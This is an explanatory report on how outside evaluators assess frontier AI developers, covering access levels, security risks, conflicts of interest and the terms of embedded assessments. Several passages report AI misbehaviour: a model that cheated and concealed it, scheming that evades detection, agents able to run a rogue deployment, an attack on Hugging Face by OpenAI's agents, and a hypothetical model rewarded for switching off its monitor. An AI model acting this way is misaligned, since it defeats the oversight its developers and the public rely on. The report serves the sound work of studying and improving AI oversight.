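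GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported this. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A developer could fairly object that neither good nor bad behaviour would satisfy such an evaluator. METR responds that ordinary testing before release can't show whether training removed the bad behaviour or only its visible signs, and that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

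### What the final version leaves out

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a similar case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A schemer can escape detection in the final version only if it chooses well when to scheme and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. At an earlier checkpoint, it might still have been clumsy or had readable reasoning. Apollo Research is very uncertain about this but thinks scheming is likely much easier to detect during training.

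It proposes that outsiders examine checkpoints, training data and the developer's decisions during training. Checkpoints are the easiest to start with, because an evaluator could send the developer a fixed set of tests to run and get the results back. Training data would show whether the developer had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks.

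The record of decisions could also show whether a developer has repeatedly responded to alarming passages in a model's reasoning by training it on examples with nicer reasoning. Each correction may be reasonable, but enough of them in effect train the model to keep its reasoning presentable, and the chain of thought is then no longer good evidence of what the model is doing.

Outsiders could do much of this while training is still under way, so it need not delay a release. But nobody has yet found a schemer of this kind outside an experiment, and Apollo Research, which hopes to carry out these assessments itself, admits that nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. That is a reason to begin with small trials, perhaps on old training runs, as Apollo suggests.

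Testing at release is also too late to catch dangers that arise inside the company, where staff may have used a model for weeks or months beforehand. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered this internal use, concluded that in February and March 2026 AI agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. UK AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life, for example when it beats the previous best scores during training or when the developer connects it to new tools.

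### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to be careful with this access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) begins its list of reasons with the weights. For the most advanced models, these cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could simply copy them. Architecture and training methods are trade secrets, and even the word probabilities in AL2 can reveal details of a model's design. Training data may include users' personal information, which privacy law may prevent the company from sharing.

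Some of the material evaluators need is dangerous in itself. A malicious evaluator, or someone who hacked an honest one, could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Transcripts of internal tests might contain hazardous details about pathogens. An evaluator that works for several companies could also accidentally reveal one company's methods to another.

Apollo Research separates secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as a new training technique. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. For short secrets, it has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, because an evaluator can remember them.

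Giving outsiders access to a model carries a security risk. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. The key only gave access to public models, but a similar theft could be much worse if an evaluator's key gave access to an unreleased one.

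### The RUSI matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, brought together developers, evaluators and security specialists to work out which kinds of access carry which risks. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts. In the resulting paper, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set types of access against types of harm and rated the combinations. These are some of their ratings:

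| What the evaluator can do | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low | High |
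| See test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. "Medium" access helps substantially but is not a main route, and "low" access contributes only a little. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. They recommend matching protections to the type of access and oppose blanket restrictions.

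The ratings do not measure how likely any of these harms is, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of the real cases they cite have little to do with evaluators, such as a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets and criminals who used Claude to develop ransomware. The LLaMA case comes closest, but Meta had handed over the model's weights, which an evaluator working through the developer's servers would never hold. The "high" rating for bypassing safeguards through prompts is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to admit an evaluator, since every paying customer can send prompts.

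The matrix is more useful for choosing precautions. A developer worried about theft can let evaluators study the weights inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that the rest of the machine cannot read. Logins that expire automatically can keep evaluators from retaining access after the project ends. Hurel and colleagues assign nearly all the technical measures to developers, while developers and evaluators share tasks such as vetting staff and reporting breaches. Charnock and colleagues say that banks, drug makers and other regulated businesses already use supervised reading rooms and temporary accounts for outside inspectors. They think such precautions could probably make AL2 safe enough, although a company would need staff to run them.

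### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in its training data, accidentally or deliberately, and later models will score higher without being more capable or safer. Even without this risk, questions about cyberattacks may be too sensitive to share.

Bucknall and colleagues use four sets to define a mutual privacy problem. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. The first overlap occurs at AL3, where the evaluator needs weights and training data that the owner guards. The second can occur even if the owner has no wish to see the evaluator's questions,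 because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and watching the evaluator work can reveal the questions.

Most outside testing runs through the developer's own servers, so the developer can in principle record every question. Some developers offer not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify that they don't. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

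In Volkswagen's emissions scandal, cars contained software that recognised an official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and changed how the emission controls worked. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need such detection software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. The developer could give evaluators one version of a model and customers another. A verifiable identifier for each version would help to expose such a switch without revealing how the model works.

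Fully protecting both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions is harder. A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass on only what each side needs, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography could in theory let a developer prove facts about a test without revealing the model. But existing proposals mostly protect the developer, and in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no method that could prove to an evaluator that nobody had recorded its questions. An early trial of secure enclaves came closer to protecting both sides, but it could run only standard benchmarks and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

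Evaluators can also miss things by keeping their methods secret from the developer. After an early evaluation by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can share what it knows about its model without seeing the tests, and that independence is worth some duplicated effort. This seems right for test questions, which lose their value once the developer has seen them. It is less persuasive for general methods. If an evaluator has only a week, a developer's advice could keep it from spending most of that time on a setup that does not suit the model.

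## What conflicts of interest do outside evaluators have?

An evaluator that a developer invites inside the company usually has something to lose by offending the developer. The evaluator may want to be paid for the next evaluation or invited back, and its staff may hope for jobs there. It may also have ties to the developer's investors or rivals, or share friends and opinions with the people it assesses. These conflicts are fairly easy to list, but showing that one of them changed a result is much harder.

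### Fees

A developer that pays for an evaluation can decide not to hire the evaluator again. The evaluator might therefore choose easier tests or describe an alarming result in milder terms. Nobody could tell this from a single report, and it might only show if paid evaluators repeatedly reported fewer or less serious problems than unpaid ones that had tested the same models with similar access.

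Evaluators disagree about whether to charge. METR takes no payment from developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Apollo generally asks for the market rate. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, asks some companies to cover its costs and accepts no funding for other engagements.

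Apollo and SecureBio refuse any payment that depends on the result of an evaluation. Apollo also turns down grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer cannot give it money beyond the fee. An evaluator paid a flat fee still has a reason to keep its client, so some reformers want someone other than the developer to pay.

An evaluator may also sell the developer something else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* is about companies that rank models using secret questions and their own expert judges, while doing business with the leading AI companies. It warns that the judges' tastes will favour models trained on the evaluator's data. Outsiders could at least look for that bias by checking whether those models do better on the evaluator's ranking than on tests run by others.

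### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's money concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original and very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch did not mention then that OpenAI had paid for the work. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, in a revised version of its paper. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems.

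In January 2025 a post on the online forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also disclosed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

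Epoch then published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch was preparing a set of about 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on those 50 than on the rest, that would suggest it had learned from the solutions OpenAI held. Epoch also began to disclose OpenAI's funding and access when describing the benchmark.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, a smaller share than in OpenAI's own test in December. The gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers or that Epoch favoured the company, because there were innocent explanations. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested, it had probably let the earlier one use more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. The secrecy was still harmful, because the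 mathematicians could not decide for themselves whether to write problems for OpenAI.

### The hope of being invited back

Evaluators who charge nothing can still want to keep a developer's goodwill. METR lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other three, produced without the developer's involvement, cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

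An evaluator that wants to work with a company again might leave out a criticism or not press for a document the company would rather withhold, and readers would have no way of noticing. They can learn more from cases where an evaluator did complain, such as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said so at the top of its report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided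 its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

This is some evidence that METR did not write the report to please Anthropic. But readers can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it. It is also hard to say which conclusion would have pleased the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Faster progress might please investors but worry regulators.

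Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. The same is true of any evaluator a company admits voluntarily. This limits what METR can force Anthropic to do, but it doesn't show that METR's published findings are lenient.

### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page notes that Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in, which METR has done for its reports on Anthropic and on the four companies' internal use of AI. These are the main conditions, as Transluce, SecureBio and Bak-Coleman describe them:

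| Subject | How an evaluator meets the standard |
|---|---|
| Control | The developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator |
| Conflicts | The evaluator publishes and follows a conflict-of-interest policy, and discloses conflicts relevant to each evaluation |
| Payment | No funding depends on the results |
| Access | The evaluator gets a model close to the one the public will use, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate |
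| Autonomy | The evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the write-up |
| Publication | The evaluator gives enough detail for readers to interpret the results, and states whether any redactions affect the conclusions |

SecureBio helped to write the standard, whose conditions on payment, access, autonomy and publication reflect SecureBio's account of its own practice. SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings.

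AEF-1 leaves evaluators a lot of room to write their own policies, and the main ones differ most over money:

| Evaluator | Fees for evaluations | Other support | Staff with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Accepts free use of models; refuses donations from employees of the leading companies | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain |
| SecureBio | Covers its costs in some cases | Lets no developer control its research | Discloses potential conflicts |
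| Transluce | Allowed, but none up to November 2026 | Accepts computing credits and donations from developers' employees | Recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |
| Apollo Research | Market rate | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation |

Donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. METR would have had to refuse this money. The gifts came without restrictions, and Transluce does not let funders control what it publishes. But these donors probably hold much of their wealth in their employers' shares, so a report that hurt Anthropic's value could also reduce what Transluce receives.

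Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, but they may understate the tie because the policy counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic a month before donating and kept their shares would not be counted in the 32%.

### Past and future jobs

An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to judge it leniently. Someone who used to work there may go easy on old colleagues or hold a grudge, but may also know where to look for problems. The best way to detect whether a tie has affected an evaluation is for a colleague without that tie to review the same evidence.

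AEF-1's main question to evaluators about conflicts of interest is only whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who resigned from one of these companies last month, or has a job offer from one, can truthfully answer no. He wrote the essay after people involved with the Forum responded to his first one by pointing him to AEF-1.

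His leading example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered "No" to that question although one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bot Mutiny recounts that METR disclosed the talks in the same report. The person declined Anthropic's offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR's answer was correct, so the case is good evidence of a gap in the checklist but not of concealment by METR.

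Bak-Coleman's other two examples concern past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, which credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report* for work on evaluations and infrastructure. OpenAI was one of the four companies in that report, and METR's completed checklist does not mention his recent job there. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Both men disclose the earlier work on their own websites, but few readers of an evaluation will look there.

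Scientific journals set a time limit on which competing interests count. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, which counts those from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. He also notes that the policy of the medical editors' committee, the ICMJE, is only about a page long. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and has 39 references. He finds that roughly a third of these are self-citations and that none are to the large literature on conflicts of interest.

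The Forum can partly defend AEF-1 because it also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, which could easily cover a recent job or a pending offer. But this duty lets evaluators decide for themselves what is relevant. With little effort, the Forum could add a direct question about the past four years, which would not leave that decision to them.

### Shares, relatives and rivals

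Anyone who owns shares in a developer may lose money if an evaluation of its models goes badly. This was an obvious concern at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when its shares were about to go on sale to the public. Evaluators can mostly avoid the conflict by keeping shareholders off the evaluation. Transluce also keeps off staff who hold a significant interest through a spouse or dependant, and it owns no shares in AI developers itself.

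Conflict-of-interest rules usually cover only the evaluator's household. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares to his sister, gets his funding from their father's charity and receives a lucrative job offer halfway through an evaluation. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this, according to Bak-Coleman. The example is a caricature, but leaving out adult siblings and close friends is a real gap, since people often care about the finances of their siblings and friends.

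Ownership by a competitor creates the opposite incentive. The evaluator might exaggerate a model's faults, in which case other evaluators would struggle to reproduce its harshest findings. It might also pass on what it learned inside the company it evaluated. AEF-1's condition on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI without breaching that condition. The evaluator would still have to disclose any shares Anthropic held in it.

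Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire would be one of its embedded assessors, who work inside the company. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Bak-Coleman says the announcements show the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control. Goodfire had announced the funding round, so OpenAI could easily have known about it and may not have minded.

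He prefers the approach of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for doctors. They treat a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A similar rule might let Goodfire's staff examine OpenAI's models and leave the final judgement to an evaluator without the tie.

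The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone somewhat further that September in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum wants no frontier AI company to own or govern an embedded evaluator, or to have other significant commercial business with one. That would rule out control by a rival, though probably not a small shareholding like the one Anthropic may have in Goodfire.

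### Donors with a stake in AI

Non-profit evaluators that refuse developers' money still need other funding. In his November essay, Bak-Coleman describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators. For example, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He is also the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received some of its donations on that fund's recommendation.

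A donor with shares might stop giving after a damaging report, or never pay for certain kinds of work. Outsiders might notice when a grant ends, but they would rarely learn about research that nobody funded. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require disclosure of donors' stakes. METR names many of its donors, so a determined reader can look up what they own, but this would be easier if METR listed the stakes it knew about.

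Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies being evaluated were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspections. The comparison is effective but not quite fair to donors like Tallinn, who has spent years warning that AI could be catastrophic. Such donors' views may make them want harsher findings even if their investments would benefit from milder ones. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build his chart of the links between companies, charities and evaluators, and he asks readers to report mistakes, so anyone relying on a particular link should check it.

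Bak-Coleman's better argument draws on METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff are to write down a conflict in full and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it. METR applies this test to its staff, and Bak-Coleman wants to apply it to the whole network of donors as well. Some reasonable outsiders surely would trust an assessment less if they knew that an investor in Anthropic had helped pay for it.

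### A small community with similar views

Many evaluators know each other and the people they evaluate. Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley runs Guidelight, another member of the Forum. He used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, which supports METR through one of its pooled funds. Several of METR's researchers came from institutes that study catastrophic risks from AI.

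METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors, and suspects that it would have to withdraw if they applied to it. Under those rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

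Critics disagree about how this closeness affects the findings. Curi reports that some critics attack evaluators over their ties to effective altruism. Yet *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, which comes from inside the AI safety community, accuses evaluators of avoiding any mention of human extinction. METR does discuss the danger, saying on its website that humanity could lose control of AI. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht focuses more on politics and lists evaluators' entanglement with the wider safety community as one of four threats to the future of evaluations in policy.

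A shared outlook probably has the most influence where the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. People who already expect AI to speed up its own development may interpret such evidence differently from sceptics. Recusal does not help here, because the replacement is likely to hold the same views. The Forum's letter more usefully suggests that companies admit several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements.

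### Telling a tie from a bias

Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a wrong finding in any of his cases. He says he is concerned with the structure and whether the public can trust it, an argument that doesn't depend on showing an error. Evidence of bias would be something like a second team with no such ties getting a different answer from the same model.

Medicine has enough studies to look for patterns of bias. A Cochrane review, which Bak-Coleman links to, pooled research on drugs and medical devices and found that studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Nobody could have proved that from one trial. Evaluations of frontier models are still few, and outsiders often cannot repeat them because the access has ended or the evidence is confidential. The lack of proven bias is therefore not strong evidence that evaluators are unbiased.

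### Too few experts for strict rules?

The main argument against banning people with ties to AI developers is that few others could do the work. Much of the knowledge about how companies train and monitor their best models exists only inside those companies, so people who have worked there are often the best qualified to inspect them. A four-year ban on everyone who had worked for a leading developer would exclude many of those people, and their replacements might miss more problems than experts with conflicts of interest would hide.

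This is a good argument against long bans, but most of the rules Bak-Coleman cites as models are much milder. *PNAS* asks authors to declare their interests from the past 48 months but doesn't bar them from doing research for that long, so the shortage of experts is no reason to leave a recent employer off a form. The heart associations let experts with conflicts speak but not vote.

Some stricter rules would also be easy to follow. Evaluators can sell shares before they start, and they can usually postpone job discussions until the report is out. When such discussions had already happened, METR had a colleague without a conflict review the work, which was a reasonable remedy. Removing the conflicted evaluator would have dealt with the problem more completely, but a team of about two and a half people would have lost a noticeable share of its labor.

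## What terms do companies set for the evaluators they invite?

A company that shows evaluators confidential material normally wants to read their report before publication. This publication review has legitimate uses, such as correcting mistakes, protecting trade secrets and fixing a dangerous flaw before attackers learn of it. The company could also use it to remove embarrassing findings. The effect of the review therefore depends on what the agreement lets the company remove, and for what reasons.

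How much confidential material evaluators see depends on the kind of work they do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outside teams test early checkpoints with their own methods since GPT-4. For GPT-5, their tests covered scheming, offensive hacking and planning laboratory experiments, among other things. Such a team can report how a model scored without revealing much about how OpenAI built it. The outsiders who reviewed the risk assessment for gpt-oss had to rely partly on unpublished drafts. Evaluators who work inside a company see far more, so the company can claim a larger share of their evidence as its own.

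For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and only afterward did METR write the public version. Companies therefore could not negotiate the wording of a finished public report, but readers may not notice where a fact is missing unless METR points it out.

OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of them, the company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before publication. Security researchers often give software companies time for the same purpose, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps criminals use it. This reason is weaker for findings that attackers couldn't use, such as a finding that the company skipped a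 test it had promised to run.

### The September pledges

Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators and give them the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September, which was much bolder than the principles OpenAI later set out. By the time of his promise, the public had learned details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in a wider call by company leaders to pace AI development.

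Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the conditions for such work. The forum welcomed the companies' interest and linked to posts by Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of several evaluation organisations, who would benefit if companies agreed to the conditions, also signed.

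The letter lists five conditions. The first is that evaluators be independent of AI companies, and the second is that each company admit several evaluators with different expertise. The third is openness about methods, findings and the terms of the work, with direct communication to the company's board. The fourth is that companies not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and that evaluators have funding that would continue despite such conclusions. The fifth is access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

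That last condition is more exact than Altman's phrase. "Employee-like" access could mean a receptionist's or a chief scientist's, and few employees of a large company can open every file. The Forum wants evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk candidly, one to one, with relevant staff.

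GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, also published a paper within days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that companies start immediately with assessments of how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned with their developers' intentions. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Companies also benefit, according to the paper, because they can keep deep access under tighter security when the evaluator is on their premises.

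### What Anthropic arranged

Anthropic has hired Accenture at its own expense. It also gave access to METR, which took no payment for its study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR's report is the best available example of how publication review can affect a finding. Its conclusion had an effect even though Anthropic redacted supporting evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how the report raised concern that companies were getting close to having AI build more powerful models by itself, and led to calls for new regulation of the practice. A heavily redacted report can therefore still inform the public, but it gives sceptics little evidence to check.

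### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had chosen Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company partly funded by Anthropic. The four have quite different jobs:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, some researchers |
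| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures its tests and monitors missed | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, the documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments |
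| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside a model during training | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

METR can choose its own priorities within the reinforcement learning run it is studying, according to OpenAI text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second project, in which METR would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. This project would follow an earlier exercise of the same kind.

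Unlike the other evaluators, Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer, although it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well be useful, perhaps more so than a public report, but outsiders should not count it as a check on OpenAI the way they might count METR's.

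The evaluations also vary in length. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, including Christmas and New Year. Apollo is sending six people for four months. If all six work full time, that is nearly four times the labour METR put into its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Neither arrangement provides the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended, and a January report could be out of date if the company changes its training methods in February. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

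### The small print

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains an unusually full account of its terms. Jacob Steinhardt, its chief executive, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, which makes for an interesting comparison:

| Subject | What the Forum's letter calls for | What Transluce agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who do comparable work | Selected models and records; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides |
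| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results | Public release of findings and evidence, apart from such redactions | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
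| The board | Prompt and unfiltered communication | Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted findings |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None at all; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |

Transluce's financial terms are stricter than the letter's, but its access terms are weaker. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Equivalent access is part of the letter's minimum for a credible embedded evaluation, so the pilot falls short of that standard.

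The redaction terms are broad because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is "non-public information", including the fact that a test went badly. Apollo's agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, sets a useful limit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce can also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

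The ban on publishing results about internal-only models worries me more for what it could hide later than for what it hides today, because readers can't weigh results they never see.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI has not released. If it finds that this model deceives users more than the released ones do, the committee of directors will learn of it, but the public will not before OpenAI releases the model. Companies often use their strongest models internally first, so the restriction covers the models for which an outside warning could matter most.

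OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people working in its offices, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. Transluce would help readers by reporting any team members OpenAI rejects. It has already promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

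Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to senior managers and to the Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which is supposed to oversee the company independently. If that does not settle the matter, Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This gives it some leverage over an obstructive manager, but people within OpenAI's own structure still make the final decision.

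OpenAI also has protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluated. A long enough wait would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer, a problem that AEF-1's checklist largely does not cover.

### A finding that rests on a conversation

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information based on its evaluators' discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

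Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a training run rewarded a model for finishing its tasks by switching off a monitor, and that the team noticed but carried on for two weeks. This would be bad news for OpenAI. It also bears directly on one of the claims Apollo is there to assess, that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards.

If OpenAI attests to the engineer's account, Apollo can publish the finding. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, such as how the monitor worked, but not to drop the finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and how much that mattered.

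If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof elsewhere, but only in the records OpenAI lets it see. The training data might show the rewards, and the records of changes to training might show when the team noticed. If Apollo found this evidence, it would not need the attestation, although the ordinary redaction rules would still apply.

If Apollo finds no proof, it cannot publish what the engineer said. It can say that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, for example by writing that it could not determine whether training had rewarded subversion. A careful reader would take this as a warning, but could not tell whether there had been a two-week failure or one engineer had misunderstood.

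OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a published remark may look like the company's official position. But the rule could discourage employees from talking to evaluators. To get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and if few people knew about the problem, OpenAI could probably guess who had talked. The Forum's condition on retaliation would protect the evaluator but does not mention the employee who talked.

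### How far this is from employee access

OpenAI's employees cannot talk freely with Apollo's evaluators. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators have overlooked.

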